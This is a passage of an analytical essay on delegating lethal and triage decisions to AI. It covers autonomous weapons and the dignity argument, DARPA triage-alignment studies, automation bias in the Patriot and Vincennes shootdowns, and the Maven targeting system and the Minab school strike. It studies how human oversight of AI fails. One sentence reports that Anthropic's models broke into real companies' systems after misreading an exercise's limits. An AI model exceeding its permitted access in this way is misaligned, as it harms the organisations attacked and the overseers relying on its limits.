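When a child is carrying a rifle, whether the rifle is real and whether the child is fighting are questions of fact. A child who takes a direct part in the fighting can lose legal protection from attack, as an adult can, but many soldiers would still hold fire. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, describes a similar case in *Army of None* (2018). A girl of about five or six walked around his team's position in Afghanistan with some goats, apparently reporting on the team to the Taliban by radio. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it. A machine that attacked whenever the law allowed might have killed her.

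Programmers could give the machine a stricter rule, such as never attacking anyone who looks like a child. That is reasonable if only the machine is at risk. If the child is aiming at soldiers, following the rule may get one of them killed, and officers would disagree about whether to keep it.

The decision to break off an attack when civilians approach the target after launch is easier to delegate. Suppose a drone has instructions to break off if anyone comes within 30 metres of the truck it is attacking. If jamming cuts the link, the software can still act on what the camera shows, but the pilot can do nothing. But one distance doesn't suit every target. The presence of two farmers should stop an attack on an empty launcher, but perhaps not on one that is about to fire at a crowded railway station. A commander can set different limits for the two situations only by thinking of both beforehand.

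An attack can lose its military value after a commander approves it. Suppose that at 10:00 a bridge is the only way for an enemy column to reach a surrounded unit, and a commander accepts that destroying it may kill a family living beside it. At 10:40 the column turns back. The bridge looks the same to the drone's camera, but the strike would now gain almost nothing and the family's deaths would be excessive. A pilot watching the video wouldn't know this either unless headquarters told them. A working link to headquarters or a permission that expires after a few minutes helps, whether a person or a machine makes the final choice.

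Schmitt's reply is therefore strongest when the target is an object and the weapon acts soon after launch and can detect the changes that matter. It is weakest when the targets are people, because their status can depend on a gesture. The ICRC made a similar distinction in 2021 by recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limits on the target type, place and duration of use for the rest.

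### Being killed by a machine's choice

The dignity argument applies even to a weapon that attacks only enemy soldiers it may lawfully attack, and that errs less often than any human. Some critics, including Asaro, say such a weapon still wrongs the people it kills. On this view, anyone who takes a life owes it to the victim to recognise what they are doing and to be able to decide against it. A machine only registers that an object matches a category, so nobody considers whether this particular person should die.

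A similar worry arises in medicine. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that when someone dies, many people want to know that whoever was responsible did their best or feels regret, and that a decision by AI can seem like "cold, unfeeling calculus". In a 2018 experiment by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, cited in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, including military ones. The result shows that this intuition is common, but doesn't establish whether it is correct.

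One reply to the dignity argument is that people killed in war rarely receive this kind of consideration. A gunner shelling a trench, for example, doesn't know who is in it. Defenders of the argument can answer that the gunner at least knows that people will die and chooses to fire, and that one disrespectful way of killing doesn't excuse another.

A better reply appeals to what the people at risk would want. Suppose villagers face a 3% chance of dying in an attack by soldiers and a 1% chance in an attack by machines (invented figures). Most would presumably choose the machines, and it would be odd to triple their risk out of respect for them. This reply is persuasive when applied to civilians, but less so when applied to the enemy soldiers the weapon is built to find, because greater accuracy makes them more likely to die. The dignity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that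 target people, and it barely applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

### In the Moment: delegating triage

Triage, or deciding which casualties to treat first, also requires judgement about lives, but without a decision to kill. DARPA's In the Moment programme, announced in 2022, uses triage to study whether experts will delegate hard choices to an algorithm that decides as they do. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, by Kitware, one of the contractors, says the second phase, which began in April 2025, aims to delegate decisions with the human off the loop. The programme is also moving into cyber defence.

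Researchers first measure the attributes that lead experts to different choices. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) studied the priority a medic gives to saving as many lives as possible and the priority given to patients likely to recover well. Each participant worked through invented emergencies. A typical question showed two casualties and five courses of action. A medic intent on saving the most lives would favour the patients with better chances over the one in the most critical condition.

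People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers turned each participant's answers into a probability distribution rather than a single score. They did the same for the algorithm and compared the two with a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = H(average of the two distributions) − average of H(person) and H(algorithm)

H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. For a yes-or-no choice, the divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. Suppose a medic takes the option that saves more lives in 80% of cases. An algorithm that does so in 60% of cases has a divergence from the medic of about 0.03, and one that does so in 20% has a divergence of about 0.28. In this simple version, an algorithm could match the medic's 80% while making different choices in many individual cases.

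Kitware's method for aligning an algorithm separates describing the options from choosing one. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, using a few worked examples as a guide, and ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the person's profile. *ALIGN* (2025), which presents software for comparing such decision-makers, includes a case in which a thief has worse injuries than another patient. The unaligned model treats the thief first because of the injuries. Suppose the language model rates treating the thief at 0.1 for "merit focus", the tendency to put patients who aren't to blame first, and treating the other patient at 0.9. For a medic whose own score is 0.8, the algorithm would choose the other patient, and for a medic at 0.2 it would choose the thief. (These ratings are invented.)

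Researchers test delegation by showing participants the decisions of several unnamed decision-makers and asking how far they trust each one and whether they would hand over similar decisions. Cohn and colleagues did not tell participants whether a decision-maker was human. In an early study of 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust. The team had asked roughly 12 questions per attribute, although its own analysis suggested that an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. In the next study, alignment predicted trust and delegation for saving the most lives but not reliably for quality of recovery. It predicted both for each attribute only after the team rescored the same data with a new method. Choosing the method after seeing the results weakened the evidence, so the finding needed a new test.

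McVay, de Visser and colleagues presented newer results in August 2026, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured four attributes:

- merit focus;
- preference for patients from one's own unit;
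- concern for one's own safety;
- readiness to search for more casualties instead of staying with the current ones.

The aligned algorithm matched all four of its targets significantly better than an unaligned baseline did. When participants had to choose between the two, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Kitware had described a goal of raising this preference from 60% to 85%.

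Alignment had a smaller effect on trust. Its correlation with trust was 0.22 when the algorithm matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. Both results make sense if people mildly prefer decisions like their own, because a mild preference can settle most choices between two options. The 85% figure also doesn't show how many medics would rather have made the decision themselves, since they had to pick one of the algorithms.

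Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in people with no medical training. Among 263 civilians, the odds of giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's triage decision matched the participant's own. Explanations helped mainly when the participant and the AI already agreed. They may therefore do little to make someone reconsider a decision they disagree with, even though that is when an explanation would be most useful.

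British military medics took part in related trials in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account from Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, they answered questions on a computer, then worked in virtual reality, and learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were assessing was an AI. The account gives no results. Hiding the AI allows a fair test of whether people like its decisions, but medics in the field would know they were delegating to an AI, and the 2018 experiment suggests that knowing this could make them more reluctant to delegate.

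An AI system can also match a person's choices without sharing their reasons. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) studies this difference in AI advisers, and *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) argues that an AI's reasoning should resemble the user's. Two medics may both treat a young soldier first, one because the soldier is likely to survive and the other because the soldier belongs to the medic's own unit. They would choose differently if a casualty from another unit were more likely to survive.

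A more serious difficulty is that the medic may be wrong. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. An algorithm aligned with a medic who always favours their own unit would break that rule whenever an enemy soldier had the more urgent injury. Similarly, a targeting algorithm aligned with a reckless officer would reproduce that recklessness in every attack. Alignment with a person can help with choices on which competent people reasonably differ, but someone still has to decide which differences are reasonable and which people the algorithm should copy.

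## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

Armed forces often respond to worries about machine errors by putting a person in or on the loop. This only helps if the person can notice an error and act on it, which is also an assumption behind the contested standard of meaningful human control. To catch a machine's mistakes, a supervisor needs:

- information that doesn't depend on the machine's own conclusion;
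- time to examine it;
- the competence to judge it;
- the authority to refuse or stop an attack;
- a way of stopping it that works.

Suppose software labels a pickup truck with a tarpaulin as a rocket launcher. An officer who sees only the label and a confidence score of 0.94 has no grounds for disagreeing. A second camera might show irrigation pipe sticking out at the back, but the officer can catch the mistake only if they have a minute to look and know what a launcher looks like. Even if they catch it, they can't call off the missile and save the driver if the radio link to the missile has failed.

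### Why watching is harder than doing

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. These parts are often the hardest, and operators get less practice for them because the machine does the routine work. For example, an air defence crew whose system handles every ordinary missile may have to step in only when a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder, a situation they may never have dealt with.

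The engineer Mica Endsley studied situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around you, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. People tend to lose it when they only monitor a system. An operator who has followed an aircraft for ten minutes remembers that it came from a friendly base, while one who looks up when an alarm sounds sees a symbol and a label and has to work out the rest in the time that remains. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, adds in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that operators who only monitor are slower both to notice a problem and to take control.

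Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished two mistakes people make in deciding how much to rely on a machine. Misuse is relying on it too much. For example, an analyst may stop opening the video after the software has been right 500 times in a row. Disuse is neglecting the machine when it would help, and an analyst who has just checked 200 false alarms may fall into it by ignoring new ones.

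Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence, even when other available information contradicts it. An officer might approve a strike on what the software labels a launcher although the video shows pipe, or fail to look at a second truck because the software didn't flag it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. People may therefore supervise a more reliable machine less effectively, even if they and the machine together make fewer mistakes.

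Frequent requests for confirmation can have the same effect. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiation-therapy machine that often halted with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator restarted the machine repeatedly and gave a patient several overdoses.

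### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Operators of the Patriot air defence system are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. According to Hawley, engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more crowded airspace, where objects are easier to confuse, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. The Army changed that instruction after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

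On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a strike mission as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the battery's crew to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide. They shot down the aircraft, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) reports that the inquiry found faults in the identification logic, the procedures and the equipment. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for such missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in the operators' training.

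Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders put the launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before the system could fire. About a week later, the system showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, an error investigators attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

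In the first shootdown, the crew had little time and little information that contradicted the label. In the second, commanders had added a safeguard, but the officer either didn't know or had forgotten that the order would release the weapons. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

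*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the shootdowns mainly to decisions made years earlier. Developers had expected operators to handle whatever the software couldn't, without properly checking that people could do so. Training relied on rote drills, and the Patriot community's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", but greater vigilance alone would not have corrected the wrong label on the Tornado.

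The Army counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements in that war, or 18%. Ding also includes the F-16, which makes three in 12. The other nine stopped ballistic missiles, which move too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. After the second shootdown, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented another such mistake, but it could have left troops exposed if Iraq had launched more ballistic missiles.

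### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The airliner flew towards the ship and didn't answer radio warnings. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

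According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data. The airliner was climbing, but a crew member reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first such report, the captain decided to fire. The crew had also detected a military transponder code. It may have come from a different aircraft, because an operator had pointed the device that reads these codes at the airport, and it didn't follow the airliner unless someone adjusted it by hand.

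The investigators couldn't explain the altitude error. One theory was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously interpret the evidence to fit that expectation. Ding reports that later researchers put more weight on information overload and poor displays. Aegis didn't show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling, so operators in the middle of a gunfight had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. If so, crew members who looked up the old number got the Navy aircraft's altitude.

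Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed the investigation and doubted that the altitude error was decisive, because the captain had less than five minutes to decide and a climbing aircraft could still have attacked. Crowe's own first account was also wrong. He had said that the plane was diving and outside its normal air corridor, but the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation found it climbing and inside the corridor.

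### Why the two cases point in different directions

The Patriot crews accepted a false classification, while the Vincennes crew misreported accurate data. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more control, but someone who knew only about the Vincennes might recommend giving them less.

The Vincennes incident is weaker evidence for automation than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification. But according to the official report, Aegis couldn't identify types of aircraft and left that decision to people. A fully automatic system would have used the correct altitude, but it would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching the ship and not responding to warnings. Whether it fired would have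 depended on the rules its engineers had written.

A quick, independent check could have helped in both cases, if one had existed. A reliable list of returning aircraft might have saved the Tornado. An airline timetable would have been less useful to the Vincennes, because Flight 655 left 27 minutes late.

People also make such mistakes without a machine's advice. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributes about half the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Human supervision can therefore add errors as well as remove them. Experiments can help show when it does more good than harm.

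### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants judged from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they completed ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most of these rounds they received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and that it had either been extensively tested or was still in testing.

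Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a moderate background know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

However, participants got only 53% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing. Changing an answer to follow advice is reasonable for someone who can't do the task, so the switching rate alone doesn't measure automation bias.

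Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring it in 2025, when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They estimate that in easier rounds where the AI gave wrong advice, cadets switched to the wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them.

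This suggests that future officers may be less prone to automation bias than the public, but it doesn't establish that their training is the reason. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right compared with the civilians' 52%, although the difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, when AI tools were less familiar. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, so their results don't cover the effects of hours of monitoring.

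The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which it calls algorithm aversion. This figure is probably too high. It is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and the paper counts 516 of these for the cadets. But the cadets played 2,360 rounds, of which 44% had AI advice and half were easier, so they played only about 519 easier rounds with advice in total. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include cases where the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

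### When a person and a machine do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

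The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

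Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. If this applies to targeting, officers will be most useful for questions they can answer well themselves, such as whether friendly troops have moved into the area. They may be least useful for checking radar images that the software reads better than they do.

Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked only a small sample of the agents' work.

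In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as a targeting officer does. But the participants included doctors, students and online workers, and average accuracy isn't all that matters in war. An officer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if he or she stops the rare strike on a hospital.

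### Reviewing 1,000 targets

Suppose, using invented numbers, that software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who sees the same evidence as the software catches 30% of the errors and rejects 5% of the correct targets. The reviewer therefore stops 30 wrong targets and 45 correct ones, and approves the other 925, of which 70 are wrong.

Suppose the reviewer also has a separate source, such as a second camera or a report from a nearby soldier, and catches 80% of the errors while still rejecting 5% of the correct targets.

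| Review | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Same evidence as the software | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
| With a separate source | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The first reviewer does better than chance, since rejecting 75 targets at random would leave the share of errors at 10%. But every approved target now has an officer's name on it, and a commander might take the name as a much stronger guarantee than it is.

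A source can look independent when it isn't. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from one faulty intelligence database, and the reviewer's second screen draws on the same database. The reviewer might catch 80% of the other 40 errors and none of the 60. That would leave 68 wrong targets, only slightly fewer than without the second screen.

Checking targets also takes time. Disputed reports said that reviewers spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by the Israeli system Lavender. At that rate, one person could review 1,000 targets in about five and a half hours. At five minutes per target, the review would take 83 hours.

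Better software makes the reviewer's job look less worthwhile. If only ten of the 1,000 targets were wrong, the first reviewer would stop three of them and about 50 correct ones. Colleagues would see that nearly all of the reviewer's objections were mistaken and might press him or her to object less, even though each of the three errors caught could have been a strike on a family's car.

### What might help

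Some evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets' results are consistent with a benefit, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to argue that training and doctrine affect how far people over-rely on similar technology. But a short introduction to AI could backfire if Horowitz and Kahn are right about people with a little knowledge. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and added incidents like the shootdowns to their training. Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. Crews probably need longer practice with difficult, unfamiliar cases, including some in which the machine is wrong.

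The evidence for forced delay is mixed. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied on AI less when the software made them wait for its advice, ask for it or answer first themselves. The Patriot commanders' second look also imposed a delay, but it failed because one order both ended the delay and released the weapons. A pause is most useful if new information can arrive during it, such as images from a second camera sent over the truck. It is little use if the officer just looks at the same picture for another minute, and it may be fatal if a missile is approaching.

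The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither confidence scores nor explanations significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. The 2026 update links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, although this could reflect other differences between the experiments. Since confidence scores are unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, it may be more useful to tell the officer that nobody has tested the software in snow. The cadets did pay attention to how well tested their adviser was.

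A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. In the worked example, a second person who independently caught 30% of the remaining errors would leave 49 wrong targets instead of 70. If both reviewers looked at the same screen and missed the same things, the number would stay at 70. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the false report that the airliner was descending, and the investigators couldn't tell whether the three had reached that conclusion independently. It would be safer to give the second reviewer different evidence and hide the first reviewer's verdict.

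Giving people a separate job is more promising than asking them to repeat the machine's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the machine's output independently. *AutoAnalysis* also links dividing the work to better results, though it can't show that the division caused them. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had assigned separate subtasks in advance, and their average benefit wasn't statistically significant. In the rocket truck example, software could find and track vehicles while an officer asked local troops whether farmers were moving pipe that day.

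Armies could also measure how many errors their reviewers catch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of how people perform with good, mediocre and poor AI advice. In the healthcare tests, experts often struggled to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes. A targeting staff could run a similar exercise by adding known errors to a practice target list, having reviewers check it at the pace and hours of a real operation, and counting how many errors they miss.

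## How delegation changes the work of commanders and staffs

A staff that adopts targeting software still has to specify what the software should look for, keep its data up to date, decide which proposals to act on, and check afterwards whether those proposals were right. This work requires different skills from choosing targets by hand, and it can go wrong in different ways.

Economists describe delegation as a relationship between a principal, who sets a goal and limits and checks the result, and an agent, who does the work. Problems arise because the agent often knows things the principal doesn't and may want something different. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver applied this idea to civilian leaders and their generals, using "shirking" to mean officers doing what they preferred instead of what the leaders wanted. Software has no reason to shirk, but it can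 follow a badly written goal exactly and still produce a result the principal didn't want.

### Mission command

Many armies teach a looser form of delegation called mission command, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The commander explains what to achieve and why, and the subordinate decides how. If the situation changes so much that the orders no longer serve the commander's intent, the subordinate may depart from them.

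Suppose a major orders a lieutenant to keep rocket trucks off a valley road until noon, while a nearby town evacuates. At ten, the lieutenant learns that the rocket crews have switched to a track along the ridge. Watching the road no longer protects the town, so the lieutenant moves to the ridge and tells the major as soon as possible. A drone with the same orders would patrol the empty road and return to base. Its programmers could let it follow the trucks to the ridge, but the major would no longer know where the drone might attack.

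Mission command works only if the commander and subordinate understand the situation and the mission's purpose in the same way. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) says that AI systems can't yet accurately interpret intent. The works it cites for this claim were published in 2020, before today's language models. These models can restate an order and explain its purpose, but newer evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. In the *MA-Bench* planning test, models made only about a third of the judgements that no document spelled out. Anthropic's models also broke into real companies' systems, partly because they misread what an exercise allowed.

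The major also has to trust the lieutenant, usually after months of watching them handle surprises. A machine's test record is a weaker basis for trust, because the results may not hold in snow or against a new kind of camouflage. Copies of the same software do behave alike, so a battalion can learn about all its drones from the failure of one. But a software update can make the earlier record out of date overnight.

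Finally, the lieutenant has to answer for the decision, to the major and if necessary to a court. Software can keep a fuller record of what it did than any lieutenant could remember, but punishing software would achieve nothing, so a person has to answer for its decisions.

These gaps are a reason to give machines only part of the lieutenant's freedom. A drone could be allowed to hold fire when its orders don't seem to fit the situation, but not to extend them to another road or type of target. This limit has a military disadvantage, since the rockets on the ridge might still hit the town. But it makes a misunderstanding more likely to cause a missed attack than an unwanted one.

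### From choosing targets to checking results

As armies delegate more steps to AI systems, people move to other jobs, each with its own bottleneck. The same headquarters can have all the jobs in the table.

| What people do | What becomes scarce |
| --- | --- |
| Choose each target | Staff to find and study targets |
| Approve lists that software proposes | Time and separate evidence for each target |
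| Set operating limits in advance | Foresight about what the system will meet |
| Watch many systems at once | Attention when several need it together |
| Audit the results | Reliable knowledge of who and what was hit |

Annett and Giordano would divide oversight among three groups. Designers would build in the basic rules, commanders would set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field would be able to override the system at any moment. Software could have more freedom when sorting intelligence, but a person would have to approve each target immediately before an attack. This arrangement depends on field supervisors having enough time to intervene.

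ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that supervision under realistic conditions turns into rubber-stamping. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds might be enough to stop an attack on a vehicle the operator already knows is friendly, but it is far too short to compare a second camera's view with the first. The rule would therefore prevent only the most obvious mistakes.

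Auditing is the easiest job to neglect because it happens after the attack. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the biggest risk is that nobody will check an AI system's answer afterwards. Without these checks, an army can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. But Military Times, citing Politico, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre by about 90% and Central Command's casualty-assessment team from ten people to one.

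### How the Army built and tested Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Maven highlights possible targets, passes each request up the chain of command for approval, and stores the damage assessment after the strike. Users see different data and screens according to their role and security clearance.

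In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the corps' 20-person team matched the performance of the 2,000-person cell that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, so the smaller team had no real enemy or civilians to deal with.

The figure of 20 also excludes much of the work behind Maven. At least 21 software companies helped develop it, and Probasco's interviewees put the number as high as 70. Intelligence agencies maintain the databases the cell relies on. Maven saved a great deal of labour inside the cell, but some of the remaining labour moved to people outside it.

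Army leaders hope that units using Maven will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to attack one. If 20 people did nothing else and one person handled each decision, they would have 72 seconds for each. That could be enough time to reject a duplicate report, but not to work out who lives in a house.

The exercises also gave soldiers practice supervising software. Developers updated the system in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps' deputy commander, still gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

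### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, cite reports of about 5,000 in the first 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds.

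US officials have confirmed that AI processed intelligence and helped analysts identify possible targets, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026). Accounts differ on what the language models did. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify "points of interest". In TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, Pentagon officials described more routine tasks, such as summarising documents and organising logistics data. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that xAI's Grok generated 2,000 of the early targets.

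Some of the disagreement may be about words. If a model reads a thousand reports and picks out a building, and an analyst then turns it into a target, one person may say that the model suggested the target and another that the analyst created it. Without records from the system, outsiders can't tell how much the analyst checked the model's choice.

Even with Maven's speed, commanders had to work out what to attack next. By July, according to O'Connor, the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. His criticism is mainly about strategy, but it also shows that once software makes targets easy to find, a staff can run short of targets worth attacking.

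### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 182 dead. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation but had not released its findings by 26 November, so there is no public official finding on what part AI played.

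News reports trace the strike to an outdated entry in the target database, which still listed the building as part of a military compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. A former intelligence analyst cited by Woodcock and Dorsey said that staff were supposed to review developed targets every three to five years, but that leaders tolerated much longer gaps.

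People may have ignored the software before the Minab school strike, although Maven's critics often worry that people will follow it too readily. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's account from three sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform included alerts about outdated intelligence and that, for the sake of "expediency", people ignored repeated warnings to recheck it.

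*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who thought the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over many years. They also thought AI might have caught the mistake by comparing old and new satellite images or searching the internet. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the error, but argue that it turned bad intelligence into attacks faster and left people fewer chances to check. O'Connor notes that other reports have cited an over-reliance on AI.

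The published evidence suggests that neglected records were the main cause. The school had stood in the same place for years, so nobody had to decide about it in seconds. If checking a target took 30 minutes (an invented figure), 50 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in ten hours, before the war began. But Woodcock and Dorsey may be right that speed made the result worse. A slower system might have forced Central Command to start with a shorter list, and the staff might have checked each entry more carefully.

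The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which credits Bloomberg, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether civilians are using a building, but it still can't correct the official databases. If CNN's sources are right, the new alerts will help only when someone has the time and instructions to act on them.

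### Lavender and the Gospel

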